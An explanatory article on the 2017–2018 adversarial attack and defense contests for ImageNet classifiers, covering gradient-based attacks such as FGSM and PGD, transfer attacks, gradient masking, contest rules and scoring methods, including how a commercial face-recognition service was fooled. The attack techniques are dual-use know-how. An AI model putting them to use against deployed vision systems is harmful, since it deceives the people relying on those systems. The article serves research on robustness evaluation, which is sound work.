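# The ImageNet adversarial attack and defense contests of 2017 and 2018

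## Adversarial examples and the three contests

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. The alteration is slight, often too small for a person to notice. A classifier here is a program that assigns each image to one category from a fixed list, such as "bus" or "lighthouse". In 2017 and 2018, three public contests set programs that make such images against classifiers built to resist them. The first was the Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition at the 2017 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (the NIPS 2017 contest). The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD 2018) and the Adversarial Vision Challenge (AVC) followed in 2018. The AVC was held at the same conference as the first contest, by then renamed NeurIPS.

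Each contest ranked its attacks and its defenses. A defense's rank reflects how well it did against the attacks that rival teams happened to submit. Anyone relying on a classifier needs to know how it would do against an attacker who has studied its particular defense, which is harder to determine. The contests are worth examining closely mainly because a defense's rank may not be a good guide to this.

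### Kinds of attack

A non-targeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong label, such as "banana" for a photograph of a dog. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' report on the NIPS 2017 contest, also sorts attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and all its weights, and can use them to compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to each pixel value does the most harm. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the architecture nor the weights, and so cannot compute the model's gradients from them.

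A black-box attacker can still use a transfer attack, which means building or downloading other models, making adversarial examples that fool them, and hoping that these also fool the unseen target. This works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. According to Kurakin and colleagues, anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer, depending on the models and the data. Attackers raise the share by working on several models at once, since an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool another.

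An attacker who can also send images to the target and see its outputs can use other methods. One is a decision-based attack, which uses only the returned label, not gradients or confidence scores. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, gave contestants a crude decision-based attack as a baseline. It blends a picture of another object into the original until the label changes.

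The contests measured the size of a change to an image in two ways. The two ImageNet contests limited the largest change to any single pixel value (the L-infinity norm), on the usual scale of 0 to 255. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. The AVC set no fixed budget and measured L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. Changes with nearly the same L2 distance can have very different L-infinity norms. For example, a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. Changing every value by 1 gives an L2 distance of about 111 and an L-infinity norm of 1. Changing a single value by 111 gives nearly the same L2 distance but an L-infinity norm of 111.

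### Three attacks that follow the gradient

Most of the contests' attacks, and many of their defenses, build on three closely related methods. All three use the loss J, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label y. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image x to increase it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, does this in one step:

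$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

If the loss were a linear function of the pixel values within the budget, the total rise in loss would be the sum, over all pixel values, of gradient times change. With each change capped at ε, the sum is largest when every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient, however small that gradient is. Thousands of small changes add up, so an image that looks unchanged can end up on the wrong side of a decision boundary.

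Real networks are not linear, and one long step can overshoot. The basic iterative method takes several shorter steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)\big\}$$

The clipping operation moves any pixel value outside the budget to the nearest value the budget allows, and keeps all values between 0 and 255. For a targeted attack, y becomes the label the attacker wants, and the plus sign before α becomes a minus so that the loss for that label falls.

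Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update from a different starting point:

$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad u \text{ random, each entry between } -\varepsilon \text{ and } \varepsilon$$

Kurakin and colleagues credit the random start to Madry and colleagues and report that it makes the attack significantly stronger. They also criticize the attack's name, because the basic iterative method projects in the same way.

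Suppose a pixel has a value of 120 and the budget is 8, so the attack may set it anywhere from 112 to 128. If the gradient at this pixel is positive, FGSM moves it straight to 128, whether the gradient is 0.3 or 0.0003. If the gradient is negative, the pixel goes to 112. Now suppose the basic iterative method takes five steps of size 3, and the gradient's sign is plus, plus, minus, plus, plus. The sign can flip midway because the other pixels are changing too. The value goes to 123, 126, 123, 126, and then 129, which is clipped to 128. PGD might start the same pixel at 114. If the gradient there is negative, the first step takes it to 111, clipping returns it to 112, and it stays there until the sign changes. The random start has led the pixel to the opposite end of the permitted range, which may produce a different wrong answer.

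Taking more steps strengthens a white-box attack but does not always help it transfer to other models. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) notes that, for a given limit on perturbation size, iterative attacks cause more errors than single-step attacks on the model used to create them, but transfer to other models at lower rates. Contestants who could not see the models they were attacking faced this trade-off.

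### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The most popular defense in the research of the time was adversarial training: make adversarial examples during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. In its modern form it is a problem with two layers, where θ stands for the classifier's weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J_\theta(x', y)\Big]$$

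The inner part looks for the worst permitted image x' near each training image x. The outer part adjusts the weights so that the network labels even this image correctly. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so researchers use an attack to approximate it, and the quality of the defense depends on the quality of that attack. Good attacks take a lot of computation. Running a 30-step attack before every update multiplies the computation needed for training by about 30. Researchers therefore settled at first for single-step attacks on ImageNet, a collection of well over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories.

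Tramèr and colleagues showed that a network trained against a single-step attack can reach a low training loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no harmful image exists within the budget. Or it can bend its loss surface sharply around each training image, so that the gradient there points in a useless direction and the single-step attack fails, although harmful images remain as plentiful as before. The second case is called gradient masking, because the gradients stop helping the attacker while the classifier's decisions are hardly any sounder. Designers can also mask gradients deliberately by inserting operations that have no gradient, or whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

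Tramèr and colleagues compared attackers with and without access to the target network, using a single-step attack with a budget of 16 on 10,000 test images. Against an ordinary network called Inception v3, examples made on the network itself caused errors on 69.6% of images, and examples made on a different network, Inception v4, caused errors on 43.8%. Access to the target helped, as expected. Against a version of Inception v3 that had gone through single-step adversarial training, access was a disadvantage. Examples made on the network itself caused errors on only 26.6% of images, while those from Inception v4 caused errors on 36.3%. The training did more to weaken the examples made on the network than to make the network resist the attack.

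Their remedy was ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed models to the training data. The network being trained cannot influence those models, so it cannot lower its loss by weakening the attack. They proved a bound on the error under a future black-box attack, but it holds only if that attack is not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training. This is a serious limitation, because defenders worry about much stronger attacks. Still, a network trained this way won the first development round of the NIPS 2017 contest, and Tramèr and colleagues then published it. Most of the top defenses in the final round built on it, and by then any attacker could download its weights.

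### Why rival teams should supply the attacks

The masked Inception v3 came from earlier work by Alexey Kurakin of Google Brain and colleagues. In their tests, it withstood single-step attacks and multi-step attacks did not transfer reliably, so they concluded that it should be safe from black-box attackers. The later experiments, from a paper Kurakin co-authored, showed that it was not. He was also the first-named organiser of the NIPS 2017 contest.

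The organisers' report explains why adversarial attacks and defenses are hard to evaluate. In ordinary machine learning, a researcher measures the error on data set aside for testing and can expect roughly the same error on new data of the same kind. An attacker, however, can send data of a different kind. A defense that survives every attack its author tried may fail against the first one its author did not think of, and from the outside a robust defense looks the same as a poorly tested one. New attacks are also hard to judge, because an impressive result may only mean that the researcher implemented the opposing defense badly. A mathematical proof could establish robustness, but deep networks are hard to prove anything about. Kurakin and colleagues offered a contest as a middle ground between a proof and a researcher's own tests, since the attacks would come from independent teams trying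 to win.

This does remove at least one person's blind spot, the author's, but the defenses did not necessarily face the attacks most dangerous to them. In the NIPS 2017 contest, attack and defense teams had the same final deadline, so attackers generally could not study a rival's finished defense. They could not query the defenses either. They earned points against all the defenses, which favored images that fooled many classifiers a little over a method that broke only one.

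Brendel and colleagues made a similar complaint. They argued that defending against unspecific transfer attacks is far simpler than withstanding attacks made for one model. They compared this to cryptography, where people trust a cipher after it has survived attempts to break that particular cipher. An attack designed with knowledge of the specific defense it faces is called an adaptive attack. With the AVC, they tried to bring the contest format closer to adaptive attacks by letting each attack query its target model.

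### The contests side by side

| | NIPS 2017 contest | CAAD 2018 | Adversarial Vision Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio (Google Brain) | GeekPwn, with Kurakin, Goodfellow and Dawn Song (University of California, Berkeley) | Researchers at the University of Tübingen, Google Brain and EPFL in Lausanne |
| Dates | 4 July to 1 October 2017 | Launch in May 2018, results on 24 October | 18 July to 1 November 2018, results on 9 November |
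| Platform | Kaggle | Online, under GeekPwn | crowdAI |
| Images | ImageNet-compatible: 1,000 for development, 5,000 secret | Secret ImageNet-like test set | Tiny ImageNet categories (200 classes, 64 by 64 pixels): 500 for development, 600 secret |
| Entries | 107 defenses, 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks | "Nearly a hundred" teams; 48 attackers and more than 20 defenses in the defense track | 352 participants in the defense track, 96 in the untargeted and 63 in the targeted attack track |

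The NIPS 2017 contest was one of five that the conference accepted from 23 proposals, according to NeurIPS's *NIPS 2017 Competition Track*. It offered no money, only the chance of a talk or poster at the conference. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, collected the entries, and the organisers ran them on their own machines. Three optional development rounds came before the final. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), the proposal for the later contest, reports that 187 people took part in the defense track, 153 in the non-targeted attack track and 107 in the targeted attack track.

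Kurakin and colleagues wanted teams to be able to reuse existing classifiers but not to tune programs to known images, so they chose a familiar problem and gathered pictures that no public dataset had used. They had an existing ImageNet classifier label the pictures, then checked the labels by hand. This probably made the images easier than ImageNet's own. *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018) reports that an ordinary Inception v3 mislabelled only 3.1% of the unaltered development images. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reports an error of about 21% for an ordinary ResNet-152 on ImageNet's validation images. The networks differ, but hardly by enough to explain that gap, so accuracies from the contest and from ImageNet are not directly comparable.

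CAAD 2018 reused most of the 2017 rules, with a larger budget and less computing time. The 2017 rules had required teams to publish their code, so new entrants could start from the previous year's winning entries. The host was GeekPwn, a hacking contest run by the security company KEEN, and prizes totaled 100,000 dollars. TechNode's *GeekPwn 2018 so you think you can fool AI* (2018), an article sponsored by GeekPwn, gives the registration period as 10 May to 31 August. A GeekPwn press release (2018) gives a total of nearly a hundred teams but does not separate the tracks. Xie and colleagues, whose entry won the defense track, report 48 attackers and more than 20 defenses, which are more useful figures for judging what a defense had to withstand. GeekPwn also staged live "capture the flag" matches under the CAAD name. KEEN's *GeekPwn 2018 Las Vegas* (2018) describes one with six teams that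 August. Those matches had their own winners, and their results don't show how teams ranked online.

The AVC received well over three thousand submissions, since teams could resubmit throughout the contest. Participation leaned heavily towards defense, with more than three times as many participants in that track as in the untargeted attack track.

Its organisers chose Tiny ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 100,000 images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, as a compromise. They thought full ImageNet would have kept many people out, because training and evaluating on it takes so much computing power. They also rejected CIFAR-10, a popular set of very small pictures, because even humans often struggle to recognise what those pictures show.

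Allowing attacks to query the models meant that evaluation could require much more computation than in 2017. In the NIPS 2017 final, each defense had to label each adversarial image once, which comes to at most about 83 million classifications for 156 attacks, 107 defenses and 5,000 images. Brendel and colleagues calculated that 100 attacks, each allowed to query 100 models 1,000 times for each of 200 images, could require two billion. At the limit of 40 milliseconds per classification, that would take up to 925 days on a single graphics processor, even with the small images.

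AVC scores cannot be compared directly with scores from the other two contests. A Tiny ImageNet classifier chooses among 200 categories instead of 1,000, its images have far fewer pixels for an attacker to alter, and L2 distance depends on the number of pixels. A defense that did well on the AVC's small images would need separate testing on large ones.

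## What attackers were allowed to see, change and compute

The three contests set different limits on what an attack could learn about a classifier, how far it could alter an image and how long it could run. A defense's rank holds only for attackers under the same limits, and most of those limits were much tighter than those a determined attacker would face in practice.

### Access to the defenses

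In the NIPS 2017 contest, an attack was a program that received photographs and a perturbation budget and returned altered photographs. A targeted attack also received the label it had to make the defenses assign to each photograph. Kurakin and colleagues ran all the attacks before the defenses, so an attack could not query a defense. Each attack produced one altered version of each photograph, and that version was used against every defense.

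The attacks did not receive the correct labels either. Sangxia Huang of Sony Mobile, who came second in both attack tracks, used an ordinary classifier to guess the label and then altered the image to make that label less likely to be chosen. Having to guess probably made the attacks only slightly less effective, since ordinary classifiers made few mistakes on the contest's photographs.

CAAD 2018 kept the same arrangement. GeekPwn describes the task in both attack tracks as fooling an "unknown classifier". But attackers knew more about the defenses they were likely to face, because the 2017 entries were public by then. Sharma and colleagues, who won both attack tracks, tested their programs on the two best defenses of 2017 before submitting.

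In the AVC, an attack could send the model up to 1,000 images it had made for each photograph, and the model returned only a label for each image. The organisers' software counted these queries and returned an error once an attack had used up its limit. Each attack made a separate adversarial example for every model it faced.

A thousand labels give an attack little information. By repeatedly halving an interval, an attack can use 10 queries to find how far an image must move in one direction before its label changes, to within about one part in a thousand. At that rate, 1,000 queries cover 100 directions, but a Tiny ImageNet picture has 12,288 values that can vary independently. Attacks therefore needed another way to choose promising directions, and most of the winners used gradients from substitute models.

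AVC teams also learned from the leaderboard. They could submit up to five times a day in each track, and Brendel and colleagues scored each submission against the current top five opponents on 200 validation images. Attackers and defenders could both change their submissions, see whether the score improved, and try again. In 2017, teams had only three development rounds to test their programs against others.

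### The published baseline of 2017

The organisers of each contest supplied ready-made programs for comparison, called baselines. The strongest baseline defense in 2017 was the Inception ResNet v2 network that Tramèr and colleagues released after it won the first development round. In that round, it labelled 95.3% of adversarial images correctly, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up among 70 submissions.

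In the final round, the same network scored 77.3% and came 56th. The release probably caused part of that fall, but attackers also had two more months to improve, and the final used different photographs.

The leading attackers used the released network. Team TSAIL from Tsinghua University, which won both attack tracks, included it among the eight networks its non-targeted attack was built to fool. Huang included it as well. According to Sharma and colleagues, TSAIL chose its networks mainly by how likely defenders were to use them. Most of the top defenses did build on the released network, so attackers who formally could not see the defenses often had their central component anyway.

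The attacker still could not see what a defender had placed around the network. Tests by Yerkebulan Berdibekov, whose defense came fourth, show how much such a hidden part could reduce errors. With a budget of 16, adversarial examples made on seven ordinary networks caused the released network to err on about 24% of images. Examples made on four adversarially trained networks, including the released network itself, raised the error to about 94%. When Berdibekov put a simple smoothing filter in front of the network and used the same examples, which the attack had computed without the filter, the error dropped to about 31%.

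A filter that takes a few lines of code removed most of the advantage of having the weights, as long as the attacker didn't know about the filter. Kurakin and colleagues warn that defenses of this kind have failed against attackers who knew how they worked. The 2017 contest rewarded such a defense without testing whether it would still work once attackers knew about it.

Targeted attacks relied even more on guessing the right network. TSAIL found that its targeted adversarial examples did not transfer to unseen models, so it concentrated on networks that defenders were likely to use. When Sharma and colleagues later ran this attack for 10 steps, it produced the chosen label on 87.4% of images against the released network, which the attack included, but on only 0.12% against NASNet, an ordinary network that it did not include. The ranking of targeted attacks must therefore have depended heavily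 on which public networks the defenders downloaded.

### White-box attacks outside the rankings

None of the three contests had a ranked white-box track. After the AVC ended, its organisers ran four gradient-based attacks with full access to the three winning defenses and two baselines. The results did not affect the rankings.

Some of the same organisers already ran a project that gave attackers more access. The Robust Vision Benchmark, which Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge started in August 2017, continuously tested submitted models against submitted attacks. Attacks could use a model's confidence scores and gradients. In their proposal for the AVC, Brendel and colleagues called this setting interesting for evaluating robustness but unrealistic as a security scenario. They placed the AVC between the benchmark and the NIPS 2017 contest.

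Brendel and colleagues also argued that an attacker loses little without gradients and confidence scores, because a defender can easily mask both. This is true of an attacker who uses the gradients without correcting for the masking, but Sharma and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who knows about the masking can readily undo it. That requires knowing how the defense works, and the AVC did not provide for that.

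In the live CAAD matches in Las Vegas, the organisers matched the teams at random, and the teams attacked one another's defenses. KEEN names TSAIL as the winner. Its account mentions no access to rivals' weights or gradients and no separate white-box ranking, although the live matches were the most likely place to find a white-box contest because teams attacked particular opponents.

At the Shanghai final in October, one target was Amazon's commercial service for recognising celebrities. The winning team, IYSWIM, got it to identify the television host Jiang Changjian as Arnold Schwarzenegger. Yicai Global's *Chinese hackers crack Amazon code so that anyone can be Arnold Schwarzenegger* reports that IYSWIM needed 20 minutes, while the other five teams failed in some 90 attempts. It attributes the success to open-source code for FaceNet, a Google face-recognition system. This suggests that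 IYSWIM transferred an attack from a public model, and nothing indicates that anyone had access to Amazon's own model.

### How far an attack could change an image

Under the 2017 rules, the budget could be any whole number from 4 to 16, but the organisers used only 4, 8, 12 and 16 in the evaluation, drawing one at random for each batch of 100 photographs. The attack received the budget with the batch and could adapt to it. TSAIL's targeted attack, for example, took 40 steps against two networks when the budget was below 8, and 20 steps against five networks otherwise. The final scores pooled all four budgets, so they do not show how quickly a defense weakened as the permitted change grew.

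CAAD 2018 fixed the budget at 32, twice the 2017 maximum and an eighth of the full range of a pixel value. Teams knew this figure while developing their programs, and Sharma and colleagues used it for both attack and defense. For their non-targeted attack, they doubled the output of an existing network trained to produce changes of up to 16.

One team's defense kept only the two most significant binary digits of each pixel value, which leaves four levels of 64 values each. A change of up to 32 can still move a value into a neighbouring level, although the team reasoned that the filter would remove any such change. For example, 90 and 100 are both in the level from 64 to 127, but subtracting 32 from 90 gives 58, in the level below, and adding 32 to 100 gives 132, in the level above. Every value from 64 to 191 can be moved to another level this way. In the team's own tests, its non-targeted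 attack still succeeded against this filter on 98% of images, and the team added further measures before submitting the defense.

The AVC did not limit how much an attack could change an image. The goal was to find a wrongly classified image as close as possible to the original in L2 distance. Under a fixed limit, an attacker has no reason to use less than the full permitted change, and can stop once the label is wrong. An AVC attack could start from a wrongly classified but badly distorted image and use its remaining queries to bring it closer to the original. If an attack failed altogether, the organisers substituted a uniform grey image.

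Measuring distance avoids an arbitrary cut-off, which can make a defense that fails at a change of 17 look as good as one that holds until 30. It also means some scored changes were large enough to notice. Brendel and colleagues show the smallest changes that the winning untargeted attacks found against the three winning defenses. The changes are clearly visible in photographs of a lighthouse and a bus, though they would not mislead a person, and are hard to see in one of a parking meter.

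### The 2017 evaluation step by step

Kurakin and colleagues divided the 5,000 secret photographs into 50 batches of 100 and set a perturbation budget for each batch, using the same budget for all attacks on that batch. They then ran every attack on every batch, and gave the targeted attacks the labels they had to make classifiers produce.

Before passing an altered image to any defense, the organisers' software clipped it to fit the budget, in the same way that the basic iterative method does after each step. An attack therefore gained nothing by exceeding the budget, and one that depended on larger changes could lose its effect. The clipping also meant that the organisers did not have to disqualify a program for a rounding error.

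Next, the organisers ran every defense on every batch from every attack, up to 834,600 runs in total. They spread the work over 100 virtual machines, where the defenses alone would have taken about 48 days if every run had used the full time allowed.

Just before scoring, the organizers set aside programs that had not finished. An attack counted towards the defenses' scores only if it had produced an image for every photograph, and a defense counted towards the attacks' scores only if it had labelled every image. This prevented attackers from earning points by making a defense crash. Dividing the published raw scores by the normalised ones shows that 145 attacks counted towards the defenses' scores and 105 defenses towards the attacks' scores.

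### How time limits shaped the entries

Each limit applies to a particular graphics processor. The 2017 contest and the 2018 AVC used the K80, while CAAD 2018 used the faster P100.

| | Time limit | Processor | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 contest, attacks and defenses | 500 seconds per 100 images | K80 | 5 |
| CAAD 2018, attacks and defenses | 1,000 seconds per 1,000 images | P100 | 1 |
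| AVC, attacks | 900 seconds per 10 images | K80 | 90 |
| AVC, models | 40 milliseconds per image | K80 | 0.04 |

The time limits in the first two contests included program startup, while the AVC allowed up to 100 extra seconds for it.

In 2017 the time limit constrained attackers far more than defenders. Four of the top five non-targeted attacks had median times between 421 and 497 seconds per batch, close to the limit. The fifth, which used a network trained in advance to produce the changes, took 76 seconds. The top five defenses took 51 to 129 seconds.

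Attackers therefore had to limit their gradient computations. TSAIL's non-targeted attack took 10 steps against eight networks, or 80 gradient computations per image. Its median time of 4.23 seconds per image allowed about 53 milliseconds per computation. Huang noticed that undefended networks were usually fooled within three or four steps, while adversarially trained ones took longer. His attack stopped attacking networks it had probably already fooled and used the later steps on the harder ones.

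CAAD 2018 cut the time allowed per image to a fifth. Sharma and colleagues adapted TSAIL's attack to the new limit, but even with the faster processor they had to reduce the number of steps from 10 to 7 to keep all eight networks. This version came seventh in a development round, so they switched to a network trained in advance. The rules limited only a program's running time, so teams could train for as long as they liked.

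For targeted attacks, the new limit reduced the steps from 20 to 10, which was too few for one method that worked when given more. Sharma and colleagues had tried resizing and padding the image at random before each gradient computation, so that the attack would depend less on the details of any one network. Against NASNet, which the attack had not used, it produced the chosen label on 0.86% of images after 10 steps, 42.5% after 100 and 71.5% after 1,000. An attacker outside the contest could run the program for longer, so a high ranking against 10-step attacks did not show that a defense could withstand the same attack with more steps.

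The AVC allowed attacks much more time, at 90 seconds per image. Some of that could be spent waiting for answers. Models had up to 40 milliseconds to answer a query, so 1,000 queries to the slowest permitted model would take 40 seconds. This limit was strict because each model had to answer so many queries, but it still allowed a model to combine a few networks, and the winning defense combined three.

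### Deterministic models without memory

Because attackers could query the models, defenders had a new way to cheat. A model that stored earlier images could detect that an attacker was sending slightly altered versions of the same photograph. If it had received the original first, it could keep returning the original's label without being any more robust. AIcrowd's official rules page, *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, therefore required every classifier to be stateless and to process one image at a time. In their proposal, Brendel and colleagues planned to check that a model's decisions did not depend on the images it had received before.

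The rules also required each model to be deterministic, always giving the same image the same label. Otherwise, a defender could have hindered attacks by adding random noise. An attack that searches for the point where the label changes uses each answer to decide where to look next, so it can look in the wrong place if the model calls an image a bus on one query and a lorry on the next. The attacker could repeat each query and take the most common answer, but making each query 10 times would reduce 1,000 useful queries to 100.

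Defenders could still use fixed noise. One of the organisers' baseline models added noise inside the network but kept it the same for every query, so an attack could work around it as with any other part of the model. A defender could also have picked a random image transformation once and applied it to every query.

Some of the most successful defenses of 2017 would have broken the determinism rule. The defense that came second that year randomly resized and padded each image, then averaged the network's predictions over 30 such versions. Rafael Moraes's defense ranked only 24th, but it still classified 53.6% of images correctly against the attack that hurt it most, the best worst-case result of any defense. Tramèr and colleagues describe it as randomly perturbing each image before passing it to their released network.

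## How submissions were scored against each other

A contest with many attacks and many defenses needs a rule for turning right and wrong answers into a ranking. The NIPS 2017 contest averaged each defense's accuracy over all attacks. CAAD 2018 appears to have counted only the images that a defense labelled correctly under every attack. The AVC measured how much attacks had to change an image before a model misclassified it. A defense can rank first under one of these rules and much lower under another.

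### The average score of 2017

In 2017, a defense earned one point for every adversarial image it labelled correctly. Kurakin and colleagues divided the points by the number of images, which gives the average score of a defense d:

$$\mathrm{Average}(d) = \frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k)) = y_k\,\big]$$

Here A is the set of attacks, |A| is the number of attacks, and N is the number of photographs. I_k is the k-th photograph, y_k is its correct label, and a(I_k) is the photograph after attack a has altered it. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company that entered the non-targeted attack track, describes the rule the same way. The development rounds used the same formula, so teams could tune their defenses for it.

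The attack scores were averages over the set of defenses, D. The first formula is for non-targeted attacks and the second for targeted ones, where t_k is the label the attack had to produce:

$$\frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k)) \neq y_k\,\big] \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{|D|\,N}\sum_{d \in D}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k, t_k)) = t_k\,\big]$$

When a non-targeted attack was run against a defense, either the attack or the defense earned a point for each image. With a targeted attack, both could fail to earn one. For example, if the attack was meant to get a picture of a dog classified as a banana and the defense classified it as a cat, neither earned a point.

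TSAIL's winning defense earned 691,044 points and scored 0.953164. Dividing the first number by the second gives 725,000 images, or 5,000 photographs under each of the 145 attacks that counted.

A single opponent had little effect on a submission's score. With 145 attacks in the average, one attack could lower a defense's score by at most 1/145, or 0.69 percentage points. A defense that got every image wrong under one attack and every image right under the other 144 would have scored 99.3%, higher than any defense achieved. An attack that completely broke one of the 105 defenses that counted gained at most 0.95 points.

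### How weak attacks raised the average

Many of the 145 attacks scored below the organisers' baselines. The best baseline in the non-targeted track was FGSM, a simple one-step method. It fooled defenses on 34.6% of images and ranked 44th among 91 entries, ahead of about half the field. In the targeted track, the best baseline ranked 24th among 65 entries.

FGSM's 34.6% figure includes weak defenses, so it overstates the attack's effect on good ones. Against the defense that resisted it best, FGSM caused errors on only 1.7% of images. Sharma and colleagues later found that the 2017 winner mislabelled 1.7% of the unaltered development photographs. The two figures come from different photographs and perhaps different defenses, but they suggest that FGSM did little harm to the best defenses. It still counted as much in their averages as the strongest attack did.

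Targeted attacks also made up a large part of the average. Eleven of the 156 attacks did not count, so between 54 and 65 of the remaining 145 were targeted. Kurakin and colleagues call targeted attacks much weaker than non-targeted ones, and for every targeted attack there was at least one defense on which it never produced the chosen label. A targeted attack that missed its label could still lose the defense a point by causing a different error, but it was not designed to do that. If a defense labels 98% of images correctly under 60 targeted attacks and 70% under 85 non-targeted ones, its average is 81.6%, almost 12 points above its accuracy against the non-targeted attacks.

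The budgets had a similar effect. About a quarter of the batches would normally have had the smallest of the four budgets, so a defense that worked well against changes of 4 but badly against changes of 16 could still get a respectable average score.

The weak attacks mattered because they did not raise every defense's score equally. A defense that resisted strong attacks but mislabeled some unaltered photographs as a result lost points under nearly all the weak ones. Because the average included so many weak attacks, these losses usually outweighed the points gained against strong attacks.

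### The worst-case scores

After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also computed each defense's accuracy against the attack that hurt it most:

$$\mathrm{WorstCase}(d) = \min_{a \in A}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k)) = y_k\,\big]$$

The average score is the accuracy a defender can expect against an attack drawn at random from the contest. The worst-case score applies when the attacker has the contest's attacks and knows which one works best on this defense. The teams' code was public, so anyone could find that attack by testing them all on a copy of the defense.

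The table shows the top five defenses, the defense with the highest worst-case score, and the organisers' best baseline.

| Rank | Team | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

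The top four teams by average score, from TSAIL in first to erko in fourth, ranked in exactly the reverse order among themselves by worst-case score. The fifth-placed team did not fit this pattern, since its worst-case score was also poor. Moraes's defense scored 8.1 points lower than TSAIL's on average but 41.7 points higher in the worst case.

The raw points show that TSAIL's errors were more concentrated than Moraes's. TSAIL's defense mislabelled 33,956 adversarial images, and one attack caused 4,408 of those errors, or 13%. Against the other 144 attacks, its accuracy was 95.9%. Moraes's defense made 92,989 errors, and the most damaging attack against it caused 2,321 of them, or 2.5%.

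The baseline, the published network of Tramèr and colleagues, has the lowest worst-case score, 1.9%. It is the only defense in the table whose weights the attackers were known to have, so its score probably gives a better idea of what an informed attacker can do. The other defenses faced attackers who had at most guessed at parts of the defense. An informed attacker could use the most damaging contest attack or design a better one, so a worst-case score is only an upper limit on a defense's accuracy against such an attacker.

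Teams had built their defenses for the average score, and some might have submitted something different if they had known that anyone would compute a worst case. The worst-case score also pools the four budgets, so it can hide low accuracy at the largest one. A defense that labelled 90%, 66%, 40% and 20% of images correctly at budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16 would have a worst-case score of 54% if the budgets came up equally often.

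For each non-targeted attack, the organisers computed the lowest error rate it caused in any defense. TSAIL's attack narrowly beat Sangxia Huang's on average error rate, 78.2% to 77.7%, but its lowest rate was 13.6%, while Huang's was 34.1%, the highest of any attack. An attacker who had to choose one program without knowing which defense it would face would have had good reason to prefer Huang's.

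### A score between the average and the worst case

The worst-case score depends entirely on one attack, and the average gives equal weight to attacks that hardly work. A compromise is to weight each attack by its strength. That strength depends on which defenses the attack fools, and fooling a good defense should count for more than fooling a poor one. The defenses' scores therefore determine the attacks' weights, which in turn change the defenses' scores, so the calculation is repeated until the scores stop changing. PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, is circular in a similar way, because a page ranks highly if highly ranked pages link to it.

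Average and worst-case scores can rank the same two defenses differently. Suppose 20 attacks each alter the same 10 photographs. Defense A labels all 10 images correctly under 19 of the attacks and only 1 under the twentieth. Defense B labels the same 7 photographs correctly under every attack. Defense A averages 95.5% (191 correct answers out of 200), but its worst case is 10%. Defense B gets 70% on both measures.

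Start by weighting each attack by the number of images on which it fools the two defenses. The 19 weaker attacks each fool Defense B three times and Defense A never, so each has a weight of 3. The twentieth fools A nine times and B three times, which gives it a weight of 12. Defense A's weighted accuracy is now:

$$\frac{19 \times 3 \times 100\% + 12 \times 10\%}{19 \times 3 + 12} \approx 84.3\%$$

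If the attacks are then rescored using the defenses' new scores as weights, and the calculation repeats, Defense A's score settles at about 82.6%. Defense B's stays at 70% because every attack harms it equally. The weighting lowers Defense A's score by about 13 points but leaves it in first place, because the 19 weak attacks together still carry more weight than the strong one. Anyone worried about an attacker who will find the strong attack would still choose Defense B.

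### The all-or-nothing score of CAAD 2018

The all-or-nothing score is stricter than the worst case. A defense gets credit for a photograph only if it labels every attack's version of it correctly:

$$\mathrm{AllOrNothing}(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\;\min_{a \in A}\big[\,d(a(I_k)) = y_k\,\big]$$

The all-or-nothing score counts a photograph as 1 if the defense classifies it correctly under every attack and 0 if even one attack succeeds. The worst-case score is based on a single attack for the whole set of photographs, whereas the all-or-nothing score in effect uses the best attack for each photograph. It represents an attacker who can try every attack on a photograph and needs only one to work.

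Defense A's all-or-nothing score is also 10%, because it labels only one photograph correctly under all 20 attacks. Defense B's is 70%. The all-or-nothing score can differ from the worst case. A third defense, C, mislabels 2 of the 10 photographs under each attack, so its worst-case score is 80%. But different attacks succeed on different photographs, and C mislabels every photograph under at least one attack, so its all-or-nothing score is 0%.

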